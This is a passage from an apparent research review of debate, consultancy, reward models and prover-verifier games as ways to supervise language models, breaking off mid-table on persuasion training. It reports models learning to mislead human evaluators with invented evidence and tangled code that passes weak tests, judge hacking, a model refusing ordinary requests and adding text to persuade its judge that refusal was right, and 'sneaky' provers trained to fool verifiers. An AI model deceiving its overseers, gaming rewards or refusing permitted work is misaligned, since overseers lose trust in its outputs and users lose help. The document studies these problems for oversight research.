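The human results for debate and consultancy come from 21 judges and 47 questions, and the 60% figure comes from a separate set of 24 questions. Human judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, whether they read a finished transcript or could ask questions during the exchange. Being able to ask questions did not make them more accurate in debates. The model judge was still much less accurate than when it could read the story (92.5%).

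Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study, told Quanta Magazine that the models were now "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results". The main results come from selecting among arguments, although the magazine described the models as trained to be persuasive. Khan and colleagues did fine-tune one debater, GPT-3.5-Turbo, on the human debates from the 2023 study. It improved but still ranked below an ordinary Claude 2.0.

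The link between ratings and accuracy is also weaker evidence about training than it looks, because a debater's rating depended most on which language model it used. GPT-4-Turbo made up fewer quotations than the others, so its debates may have been more informative for reasons unrelated to selection. Among debaters using the same model, accuracy did tend to rise with N, though less clearly when a model other than the judge picked the arguments.

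### How much the hidden story contributed

Comparing judges who see a debate with judges who see no arguments doesn't show that arguing is useful, because a judge who cannot see the story will benefit from almost any reliable information about it. Khan and colleagues tested one version where the debaters could only quote the story and another where they could only argue. The model judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone. Parrish and colleagues' crowd workers had also benefited from the quotations but not from the arguments.

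Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on verified evidence. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell that the story was invented.

They had also tried debate without hiding anything. With GPT-4 as both debaters and judge, accuracy was lower on nine of ten standard benchmarks than when a model answered alone. The exception was TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. With GPT-4 debaters and a weaker judge, Claude 2, they found no improvement on general-knowledge questions. They suspected that Claude 2 was not good enough at weighing arguments.

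Models also often gave up when told to defend a wrong answer. On a mathematics problem, for example, a debater might admit the error in its own solution. This makes the judge's job easy, but it provides no evidence about a model that is trying to deceive. Stories cause fewer of these problems because a long story usually contains something that seems to support the wrong answer, so debaters can argue both sides properly. This was one of the team's reasons for recommending QuALITY, the task on which debate worked best.

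### Whether consultancy was a fair comparison

Comparing debate with consultancy avoids part of the problem, since a consultant also supplies quotations. But the result then depends on how readily the judge agrees with whoever is speaking. In Khan and colleagues' study, debate beat consultancy by 10 percentage points with human judges and by 22 with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The researchers found that their model judges were sycophantic and sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified.

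Much of debate's larger lead with model judges may therefore reflect a weakness of the judge that better training could remove. Giving the judge more rounds in which to ask questions raised accuracy in consultancy, which Khan and colleagues attribute to the judge becoming less sycophantic. Extra rounds did not raise accuracy in debate.

*Open consultancy* (Roger, March 2024) objected to assigning the consultant a random answer. It proposed instead to let the model choose its answer and to train it to make the answer and its justification as convincing as possible. If true answers are easier to defend, a model trained this way has a reason to choose them, even if it would otherwise prefer to deceive. Debate would then have to outperform a consultant that is usually right.

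Akbir Khan, the first author of the debate study, disputed this in a reply. A judge who isn't an expert might find a proof that the square root of 3 is rational just as plausible as a proof that it is irrational, and would accept either one if they read it alone. In a debate, the judge can compare the two, and Khan argued that this comparison makes the truth easier to defend.

As Khan pointed out in reply, Roger's proposal depends on a judge finding true answers more convincing even without hearing the other side. That may hold for some subjects and not others. The existing experiments could not settle the question, because nobody had yet trained a consultant that chose its own answers.

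### Nine tasks at Google DeepMind

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues tested both objections on a larger scale, using nine tasks with 128 questions sampled from each. Three tasks hid an article from the judge, as in the earlier work. The other six hid nothing. Five of these covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and one used questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the debater and the consultant, and four models of different strengths acted as judges.

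Debate beat assigned-side consultancy on all three types of task. When the article was hidden, every judge except the weakest also did better with a debate than without help. But every judge did better reading the article than relying on a debate about it.

When nothing was hidden from the judge, the advantage over answering alone mostly disappeared. These are the results for the five text-only tasks:

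| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the debaters, which were copies of it. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most relevant judges, and with these there was little or no benefit. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, there was no significant difference.

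The researchers suggest that the judges may have been at a disadvantage. Developers train and test models mostly on answering questions, so judging a debate was unfamiliar. Radhakrishnan's results give this idea some support, since training the judge had improved its accuracy. Elasky and colleagues, among others, have since returned to tasks without hidden text.

Kenton and colleagues also tested letting the model choose its answer. It chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the image questions. With a hidden article, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, and weaker judges did better in consultancy. As Roger had argued, debate's lead over consultancy depended heavily on assigning wrong answers.

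In open consultancy, the consultant persuaded the judge about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected some correct ones. Catching wrong answers could matter more for training than higher overall accuracy, because training has to reward right answers more than wrong ones.

This was only a partial test of Roger's proposal, because the proposal depends on training the consultant to be convincing, and Kenton and colleagues had not trained their model for either role. They took existing transcripts in which the model had been assigned an answer to argue for, and used those where that answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly.

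Kenton and colleagues also checked whether more persuasive debaters led to better verdicts. On questions about an article hidden from the judge, stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, though the effect was smaller than in Khan and colleagues' study. On questions without a hidden article, they found little sign of an effect. Choosing the best of four arguments, a form of best-of-N sampling, raised a debater's Elo rating but did not clearly raise the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues called this a mildly negative sign for training, since best-of-N is meant to imitate the effect of training.

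Kenton and colleagues' results are not exactly comparable to Khan and colleagues' best-of-16 results, because Kenton and colleagues chose from fewer arguments and had the debater model pick the most persuasive one. Khan and colleagues chose using the judge's preferences, which is closer to reinforcement learning. Later in 2024, Arnesen and colleagues reported the first gain in judge accuracy from training the debaters themselves.

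## Self-play training on reading comprehension, 2024

In 2024 Arnesen and colleagues trained a small language model to win debates and found that a judge became more accurate as the model got better at winning, even though the judge did not change. The 2023 attempt at Anthropic had found no clear link between debating skill and judge accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues also trained the same kind of model as a consultant, with the same judge, and it too became more convincing, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

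The researchers compared the two models and devised extra forms of consultancy, and the results give some evidence about why debate helped. Replying to the opponent seems to have contributed very little, which counts against the original case for debate.

### The debaters and the judge

The questions came from QuALITY-HARD, the harder part of the QuALITY set. As in Khan and colleagues' study, one debater defended the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one, and the judge saw the story only through their quotations, which software marked as genuine or not.

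Each debate had two turns. First, each debater wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's. Each then read both openings and wrote a second speech, again without seeing the other's. The judge read all four speeches, chose a winner and gave its confidence, from 50% to 100%.

The debater was Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters. The stories can exceed 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than the original model can process, so the researchers used a version that another company had adapted for long texts.

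The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, a much more capable model than the one trained to argue. The researchers fine-tuned it on 851 debates and 760 consultancies from the studies by Michael et al. and Khan et al. It learned to reproduce the verdicts and confidence of the human judges in those studies, who had been wrong about a tenth of the time. Radhakrishnan had instead trained a judge on the correct answers.

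The researchers fine-tuned the judge to make it less inclined to agree with consultants and better calibrated. A calibrated judge is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Calibration matters because the judge's confidence becomes the debater's reward. If the judge were 99% sure of nearly every verdict, a slightly better speech would often earn the same reward as a much better one. The researchers got the best calibration by using the probability the judge assigned to each debater's name instead of the percentage it wrote down.

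When judging a consultant, the model also received instructions that made it harder to fool. It was told that half of all consultants defend the wrong answer, that it should trust only verified quotations, and that it should rule against a consultant whose arguments seemed weaker than they would be if the answer were true.

### From imitation to pairs of speeches

Training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the debater learned to imitate 2,574 speeches, 564 from human debaters and 2,010 from GPT-4-Turbo. The GPT-4-Turbo speeches were the best of 32 attempts, chosen in Khan and colleagues' study. The researchers mixed in 1,716 ordinary instructions with answers so that the model would not forget how to follow instructions. They trained the consultant in the same way on 2,530 consultancy speeches.

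In the sample transcripts, the original Llama model opens with "Ladies and gentlemen" and quotes nothing from the story. After fine-tuning, it quotes the story but often repeats the same few sentences until it runs out of space.

To improve further, the model had to learn which of its own speeches worked. The researchers used a procedure called branching rollouts. In each debate they designated one debater as the target, and its opponent was a copy of the same model. The procedure has four steps:

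1. The target writes two different openings, and the opponent writes one. This produces two versions of the debate.
2. In each version, the target writes two different second speeches, and the opponent writes one. There are now four complete debates.
3. The judge reads each debate and gives its confidence in the target's answer.
4. Each second speech gets the judge's confidence from the one debate it appears in. Each opening appears in two debates, so it gets the average of two.

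One round therefore produces three pairs of speeches to learn from: one pair of openings and two pairs of second speeches. Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer at the same point in the debate, so the difference in their scores can't come from one answer being easier to defend.

The researchers used 1,252 questions and made each answer's defender the target once, which gave 7,512 pairs. They trained the model on these pairs and had the improved model generate another 7,512. Then they went back to the fine-tuned starting model and trained it on both sets combined. The reported results come from checkpoints (saved copies of the model) of this last run.

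### The training objective

Standard DPO uses only the information about which of two speeches was better. Arnesen and colleagues changed it to take account of how much better. For two speeches, *y*₀ and *y*₁, they first calculate how strongly the model should prefer *y*₀:

P = σ(γ·r(*y*₀) − γ·r(*y*₁))

They then calculate how strongly the model currently prefers it, compared with the model before this stage of training:

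Pθ = σ(β·[log(πθ(*y*₀)/πref(*y*₀)) − log(πθ(*y*₁)/πref(*y*₁))])

Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss that brings the two numbers together:

loss = H(P, Pθ) − α·log πθ(*y*₊)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for debate |
|---|---|---|
| r(*y*) | Score of speech *y*, which is the judge's expected confidence in its side | 0 to 1 |
| σ(z) | The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability | |
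| γ | How strongly a difference in scores affects the target | 7 |
| P | Target preference for *y*₀ over *y*₁ | |
| πθ(*y*) | Probability that the model being trained would write *y* | |
| πref(*y*) | Probability that the reference model, which stays fixed, would write *y* | |
| β | How strongly the loss discourages drift from the reference model | 0.5 |
| Pθ | Preference implied by the model's current probabilities | |
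| H(P, Pθ) | Cross-entropy, −P·log Pθ − (1 − P)·log(1 − Pθ), which is smallest when Pθ = P | |
| *y*₊ | The speech with the higher score | |
| α | Weight of the extra term | 0.005 |

The extra term makes the better speech more likely in absolute terms. Without it, the model could satisfy the preference by making both speeches less likely and the worse one much less likely. The paper prints this term as +α·πθ(*y*₊), which would make the better speech less likely if training minimised it. According to the text, the term should raise that probability, as the usual form −α·log πθ(*y*₊) does.

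Suppose the judge's average confidence is 0.8 after one opening and 0.6 after the other. The difference is 0.2, which γ multiplies to 1.4, and σ(1.4) is about 0.80. The model should therefore learn to prefer the better opening with a probability of 0.80. A full round might look like this:

| Pair of speeches | Scores | Difference | Target preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openings | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
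| Second speeches after the better opening | 0.85 and 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Second speeches after the worse opening | 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.94 |

Standard DPO would set the target at 1 for all three pairs, and also for a pair scored 0.61 and 0.60, where the difference is probably noise. The modified version gives that pair a target of about 0.52, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference model and Pθ is 0.5. β halves the part of the formula in square brackets, so that part must rise to 2.8 for Pθ to reach 0.80. The better opening must then become about 16 times as likely, relative to the worse one, as it was before training. This is a modest change for a text of hundreds of tokens, because small changes in the probability of each token multiply. If the target were 1, no change would be large enough to reach it.

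The researchers also tried two other rewards, the logarithm of the judge's confidence and its log-odds. After one iteration, these versions beat standard DPO, with win rates of 67% and 71%. But they won only 41% and 42% of the time against the version that used the confidence directly, so the researchers kept that one.

### What the debater learned

The researchers tested the checkpoints on 433 questions about stories that had not appeared in the fine-tuning transcripts. The debater's win rate against an average debater from the same tournament, calculated from Elo ratings, rose from 31% before preference training to 67% by the end. In direct matches against the starting model, the fully trained model won 82.5% of the time.

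The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when the fully trained model debated a copy of itself than when the starting model did (p < 10⁻⁶). Neither the reward nor the judge's training used the correct answers.

Four points is about 17 of the 433 questions. One debate per question could not produce such a small p-value, so the test presumably used repeated debates or the trend across checkpoints. If so, the result is strong evidence of improvement on these questions but weaker evidence of improvement on new ones. Radhakrishnan's 2023 test had a standard error of about two points, so it could easily have missed an effect of this size.

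The most obvious change in the debater's behaviour was that the fully trained model's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the starting model's. This should help a judge who cannot see the story. When human judges got debates wrong in Khan and colleagues' study, it was usually because the debater with the correct answer had argued badly, most often by choosing poor quotations.

It also makes the result harder to interpret, because the judge may have become more accurate either from better arguments or from seeing about twice as much of the story. To separate these two explanations, the researchers would have had to hold the number of quoted words constant. On a task where the judge can already see everything, extra quotes would give it no new information.

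### What the consultant learned

The researchers trained the consultant the same way, but with a γ of 10 and no opponent. At the start, the judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues suggest this rate was low because the judge had learned from consultants that were more skilled, or at least wrote differently. By the end, the rate was 50%, or 52% according to another passage in the paper.

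The judge was no more accurate with the trained consultant than with the starting one. Accuracy in single consultancy averaged 68%. If it was about 68% throughout, the formulas for win rate and accuracy imply that, as the consultant's win rate rose from 36% to 50%, the judge went from accepting about 54% of correct consultants to about 68%, and from about 18% of incorrect ones to about 32%. Training would then have made the consultant more convincing by the same amount, about 14 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong.

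The consultant won 50% of the time, so the judge could in principle have been right every time. The limit on judge accuracy that applies when a consultant nearly always wins therefore can't explain this result.

Khan and colleagues' more sycophantic judge became less accurate as consultants grew more persuasive. The accuracy of the judge in this study stayed level, so using a better judge removed that harm but did not make consultancy training useful.

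Training changed the consultant's speeches in ways that would not help anyone find the truth. The fully trained model used 70% fewer quotations than the starting model, although this figure varied so much that the trend was barely significant. In its second speech, 98% of the material it quoted repeated its first speech, even though it was instructed to present something new.

One sample question asks why a character named Burnett collected a 99th body. The trained consultant's second speech repeats its first almost word for word and puts its evidence in ordinary quotation marks instead of the format the software could verify. In the other sample, the consultant quotes a line in which one character accuses another, "You've had your eye on her for some time", and attributes it to the accused man. The software marks the quotation as genuine because it checks the words and not the speaker.

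### Persuading a different judge

To test whether the debaters and consultants had merely learned the weaknesses of their own judge, Arnesen and colleagues had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, judge them without giving it any special training.

For debaters, win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, so a checkpoint that did well with one judge almost always did well with the other. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51. The researchers think the consultant may have learned things that persuade only its own judge, which would be an early form of judge hacking.

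The gap between the two correlations may overstate the difference between debaters and consultants. An untrained judge tends to agree with any consultant, which leaves less variation between good and bad consultants and could by itself lower their correlation. The high correlation for debaters isn't conclusive either, because two models from the same company may share weaknesses, but it does make it unlikely that the debater won mainly by exploiting something peculiar to the fine-tuned judge.

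### Separating exposure from refutation

The forms of consultancy add the features of debate one at a time. These are the judge's accuracies, averaged over all checkpoints. A question counts as easy if the starting debater chose the correct answer when the researchers let it choose a side to defend. It did so 66% of the time.

| Protocol | All questions | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
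| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Hearing a case for each answer, even in separate sessions, adds about four points. If one case is strong and the other weak, the average of the two verdicts will usually favour the answer with the strong case. Putting both cases in the same transcript adds about three more points, because the judge can compare them directly. Seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate therefore don't require either side to know the other's arguments.

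The last two points have two possible causes. Models in a debate can reply to each other, and they were also trained differently from the models in double consultancy. Debaters learned to win against an opponent, while consultants learned to persuade a judge who heard only them.

Arnesen and colleagues separated these with another experiment, in which they trained new models to give only one speech. Nobody can reply in a one-turn debate, so for the judge it is the same as double consultancy, and only the models' training differs. Two results from this experiment are important:

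- Judges were as accurate with one-turn debates as with two-turn debates, so the chance to reply made no measurable difference.
- Early in training, judges were equally accurate with debaters and consultants. From about halfway through, they were more accurate with every debater checkpoint than with any consultant checkpoint, and the difference was significant for all but the last consultant.

The remaining advantage of debate therefore seems to come from training against an opponent. The researchers suggest that repetition and unsupported claims look worse next to a speech with evidence, so the model gains less by using them. A lone consultant doesn't face this comparison. Either side can repeat itself, so a model that wins that way doesn't help the judge tell which side is right.

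Judge accuracy also rose with the debater's skill in the one-turn experiment, so the use of single speeches alone doesn't explain why the 2023 attempt at Anthropic failed. In one-turn consultancy, both single and ensembled, judge accuracy rose slightly with the consultant's skill, but the trend was not statistically significant. These results don't show that training a consultant can never help.

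### What this means for the original argument

Irving and colleagues expected debate to work because a debater can point out a flaw that the judge would miss. In this experiment, the judge seems to have decided mainly by comparing the evidence for the two answers. If that is generally true, a developer could ask a model for the best case for each answer and show both to the judge, without rebuttals. *Confirmation bias* later tested a format similar to double consultancy with human participants, and its review of earlier work describes double consultancy as the strongest baseline in this experiment.

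Arnesen and colleagues offer two explanations for why replies didn't help. The debaters may not have refuted each other meaningfully, or the judge may not have used their refutations. The sample transcripts suggest that poor refutation was at least part of the problem.

In one debate, the debaters disagree about whether a man wants to ask his girlfriend to marry him forever or to live with him for a while. Debater B quotes the man's planned speech about "needing a wife for at least a year or two". Debater A replies that this quotation is not in the story, then gives the same line as the correct version. The software had already marked B's quotation as genuine. Debater A had also made the accusation in its opening, before it could have read anything by B.

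In the other transcript, the question is how many times Mrs Perkins runs into a woman named Darling. One debater quotes a passage in which Darling and a companion sit down across from Mrs Perkins. The opponent replies that Darling was meeting the companion, not Mrs Perkins. Both replies look like refutations, but either would mislead a judge who believed it.

The type of question may also have made refutation less necessary. When the correct answer has better quotations behind it, the judge can compare the evidence. Refutation should matter more when a false case looks as good as a true one, for example in a long proof with one mistaken step. A judge who saw that proof beside a correct one would not know which was wrong unless somebody pointed out the mistake. The experiment did not test this situation, so it neither supports nor refutes Irving and colleagues' argument.

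The results on hard questions are weak evidence that interaction, or training for it, could matter more as questions get harder. Debate and double consultancy were almost equal on easy questions, but debate was ahead by 3.7 points on hard ones, which accounts for most of the overall difference. Judge accuracy also rose with debater skill on both kinds of question (p < 10⁻⁴ for each), so the improvement from training extended to hard questions.

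Whether later evidence shows that refutation helps the judge depends on what counts as a reply. Elasky and colleagues used models that they had not trained to debate, on programming and logic tasks where the judge could see the whole problem. The judge did no worse when they removed the later rounds of rebuttal, which resembles the 2024 finding. But their critic had read the proposer's answer before writing its first critique, so that critique was already a reply. It could, for example, give an input that made the proposer's program fail. This first critique provided most of the benefit of debate in their experiment. In the 2024 study, each debater wrote its opening without seeing the other's.

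### How far the result reaches

The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was weaker than the debaters only in that it could not read the stories. It was far more capable than the debaters' model, Llama-3-8B, and would have answered the questions better than the debaters if it had been able to read the stories. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in access to a text may be a poor substitute for a gap in reasoning ability.

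The researchers also tested only reading comprehension, the type of task on which Google DeepMind's 2024 study had found debate most useful. They mention one preliminary result on general-knowledge questions, where GPT-3.5 successfully judged debates between GPT-4-level models. They do not rule out that stronger debaters would learn to confuse the judge with obfuscated arguments. Their eight-billion-parameter model was very unlikely to produce such arguments, since it misread its own quotations.

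The training was also fairly light, with two rounds of preference training and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. This gave the debater less chance to find the judge's weaknesses than a long run of reinforcement learning would have. The sample speeches all break off at about the same length, often mid-sentence, which suggests that the debater couldn't win by writing more. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic without a word limit learned to win that way.

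In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, a co-author of the paper, said the research had a more basic gap, because it had so far shown only that a supervisor could become more accurate, while the aim is to train more accurate models. He thought models were still not very good at debating or judging, and that debate might need as much human feedback as developers already put into RLHF. He also said it was unclear how a judge should choose between two wrong answers in a way that moves the model towards the right one.

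The 2024 experiment assigned debaters their sides, so it could not measure proposer accuracy. Arcadia Alignment later studied whether a proposer that wins more debates also gives more correct answers.

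## Training one model to convince a checker

Developers already train most language models in a way that resembles open consultancy. In RLHF, the model chooses its own answer, and a person rates it without hearing a counterargument. Arnesen and colleagues' consultant, which had no opponent, became more convincing but did not make its judge more accurate. Kenton and colleagues included a single-player run as a baseline in their 2026 study.

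People are too slow and expensive to rate every output, so in RLHF the developer usually collects some ratings, trains a reward model to predict them, and trains the language model on the predictions. The language model can then earn reward by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. If only the reward model makes those mistakes, people will probably notice that the outputs are bad. But the reward model learned from people's ratings and may have picked up their mistakes too, and a language model that exploits those also gets better at fooling people.

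### Wrong answers that people accepted

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two tasks. In one, a model picked one of two answers to a QuALITY question and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, a model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a collection with about 34 tests per problem. Both models had about seven billion parameters.

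For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated the human judges in Khan and colleagues' study, and the other learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. They meant this to imitate a hurried reviewer, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

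For each task, the researchers then asked people to judge 250 outputs from before training and 250 from after it, without telling them which was which. The 35 evaluators on the reading task could consult the story and had three minutes per question. The ten on the programming task were students with Python experience. They had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' accuracy | Wrong outputs accepted |
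|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated judges | +6.0 points | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' own accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions the model got wrong.

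The outputs had become harder to judge, though the evaluators were no less careful. They used the full three minutes on the reading task, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained one did it more convincingly and was less likely to contradict itself. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs with fewer helper functions. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote.

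Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less. The other models' misleading outputs therefore came from their reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

### What the reward model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found two serious problems with the reading task. The reward model never saw the story, and the model being trained saw only the first few hundred tokens of stories that averaged about 5,000. For 86–88% of the questions, this was not enough to work out the answer, so the model could raise its reward only by sounding convincing. When they reran the training, the model ended up giving the same letter as its answer about 98%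 of the time.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both the model and the reward model the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. When they withheld the full story again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward still did not rise at the expense of accuracy. The missing text alone therefore does not explain the original result.

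Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators don't have time to check long texts and the judges in Khan and colleagues' study had not read the stories either. But unlike the reward model, those judges had quotations that software had verified, and in debates they also heard from an opponent.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or test the other reading reward. The cuts were less severe in the programming task, affecting about a third of the problems, though a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. The human verdicts are still valid measurements of the models that Wen and colleagues trained, but on the reading task they show what happens when the reward contains almost no information about the truth, which isn't normal in RLHF.

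The corrected run is also good evidence that training can work without an opponent. When the reward model could read the same story as the model it rated, training on its approval alone raised accuracy by 23 points. An opponent matters most when the judge can't check the answer itself.

### A judge that reasons before scoring

A stronger judge might solve the problem without an opponent. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on open-ended instructions, such as requests for an essay. These have no answer key, so the researchers used scores from gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as the standard. They fine-tuned smaller judges to reproduce those scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first reasoned in a style learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. The researchers then trained three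 small language models to earn high scores from these judges.

When the judge scored without reasoning first, most models eventually got its highest possible score, while gpt-oss-120b rated them lower and lower. Larger judges only delayed this. With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b also rose, slowly at first and then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 training steps.

Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that this apparent success was misleading. The model they studied most closely, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, had stopped doing what users asked. It refused ordinary requests and added text designed to convince the judge that refusing was correct. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions several times to warn about this tactic, but the judge, gpt-oss-120b, still accepted the refusals.

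The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a standard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which ranked the model above the far more capable Gemini 2.5. This result weakens a common check for judge hacking, used by Arnesen and colleagues on their debaters, which is to see whether a second judge agrees with the first. Both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b date from 2025, however, and newer judges may be harder to fool.

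Testing the judges on a fixed set of outputs would not have revealed the problem either. A judge with 14 billion parameters that scored immediately had an agreement of 87.8 with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect, and a reasoning judge with four billion parameters had 85.9. The larger judge looked slightly better, but gpt-oss-120b gave low scores to the models trained against it. A fixed test contains few of the outputs that a model will produce once it is rewarded for finding the judge's mistakes.

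Liu and colleagues also tried a version with some competition, in which the judge compared the Llama model's outputs in pairs and each output's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The model again learned to deceive, partly by adding invented requirements that made the judge mark the other output down. Training against an opponent had helped in Arnesen and colleagues' one-turn experiment, even though neither side could reply, but here this kind of competition did not prevent judge hacking. Both outputs came from the same model and could contain the same trick, and the model had no chance to point it out in a competing output.

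### Training a prover and a verifier in turns

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to make a single model's answers easier to check. They used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems with known answers.

They first trained a model only to get the answers right. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate, so the additional correct answers would be of limited use to a supervisor who couldn't tell they were correct.

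Their alternative was a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier, which scores them. Each round has three steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using the answer key.
2. They train the prover by reinforcement learning. For each problem, a prompt tells it to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that convince it.
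3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data. Both models then go back to their starting weights for the next round.

In the version that worked best, the reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for the same problem and role. These are example values:

| Solution | Score relative to average | Helpful prover's reward | Sneaky prover's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
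| Correct and convincing | +0.8 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong and convincing | +0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Unconvincing, correct or wrong | Below 0 | −1 | −1 |

A helpful prover therefore loses more for a correct solution that doesn't convince the verifier than for a wrong one that is slightly convincing. A version that put correctness first worked worse. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that its helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

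Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes. Later ones might have a single flaw, such as an equation that didn't match the wording of the problem.

As the rounds went on, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and it solved substantially more problems than the starting model. The contractors also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

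The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". The loss may be larger than necessary, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. They suggest letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to rewrite the solution for people.

The game worked when the verifier's initial training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training on the game became unstable. When the verifier was the same size as the prover, the solutions became hard for people to check, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes more easily.

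### The adversary, the retrained verifier or the answer key

Unlike in ordinary RLHF, one role in this game earns reward for deception, the researchers retrain the verifier on the resulting solutions, and the rewards depend on the answer key. Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version without roles, in which the prover's reward was the verifier's score. They still used the answer key to retrain the verifier between rounds.

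| Training | Answer key used for the prover's reward | Verifier retrained | Sneaky role | Effect on human checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Yes | No verifier | No | Solutions became harder to judge |
| Verifier's score only | No | Yes | No | No significant change |
| Full game | Yes | Yes | Yes | Helpful solutions became easier to judge over the rounds |

Rewarding correct answers was not enough to make solutions checkable. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness, the reading model's explanations also left evaluators unsure, because nothing rewarded the model for explaining well.

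Retraining the verifier seems to help against judge hacking. In the version without roles, the prover generally took longer in later rounds to find outputs that exploited the verifier, and some verifiers became so robust that it found none within 8,000 training steps. Wen and colleagues' reward models and Liu and colleagues' judges stayed fixed, so the model being trained kept getting reward for exploiting any weakness it found.

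The sneaky role's contribution is less clear. The version without it produced no clear benefit for people, but that version also removed the answer key from the prover's reward, so either change could be responsible. Its human results also come from a pilot study with design flaws. Separating the two changes would have required another run that rewarded the prover for correct, convincing solutions without a sneaky role.

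The sneaky role requires an answer key, because the researchers need it to know which solutions are wrong. This is the main difference from debate, where the judge's verdict determines the opponent's reward. The sneaky prover also never answers the helpful one. Kirchner and colleagues compare their set-up to consultancy, since the verifier doesn't see both sides at once. They hope that a model trained on problems with known answers would stay checkable on problems without them, but they did not test this.

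### Training a model to persuade people

A model trained to convince a checker may also become better at convincing people in general. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied persuasion training directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 language models discuss political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and measured how far people's opinions moved on a 100-point scale. They also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims.

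The researchers tried two training methods on open Llama models. In the first, they fine-tuned the model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. In the second, they trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose the highest-scoring of at least 12 replies at each turn.

| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
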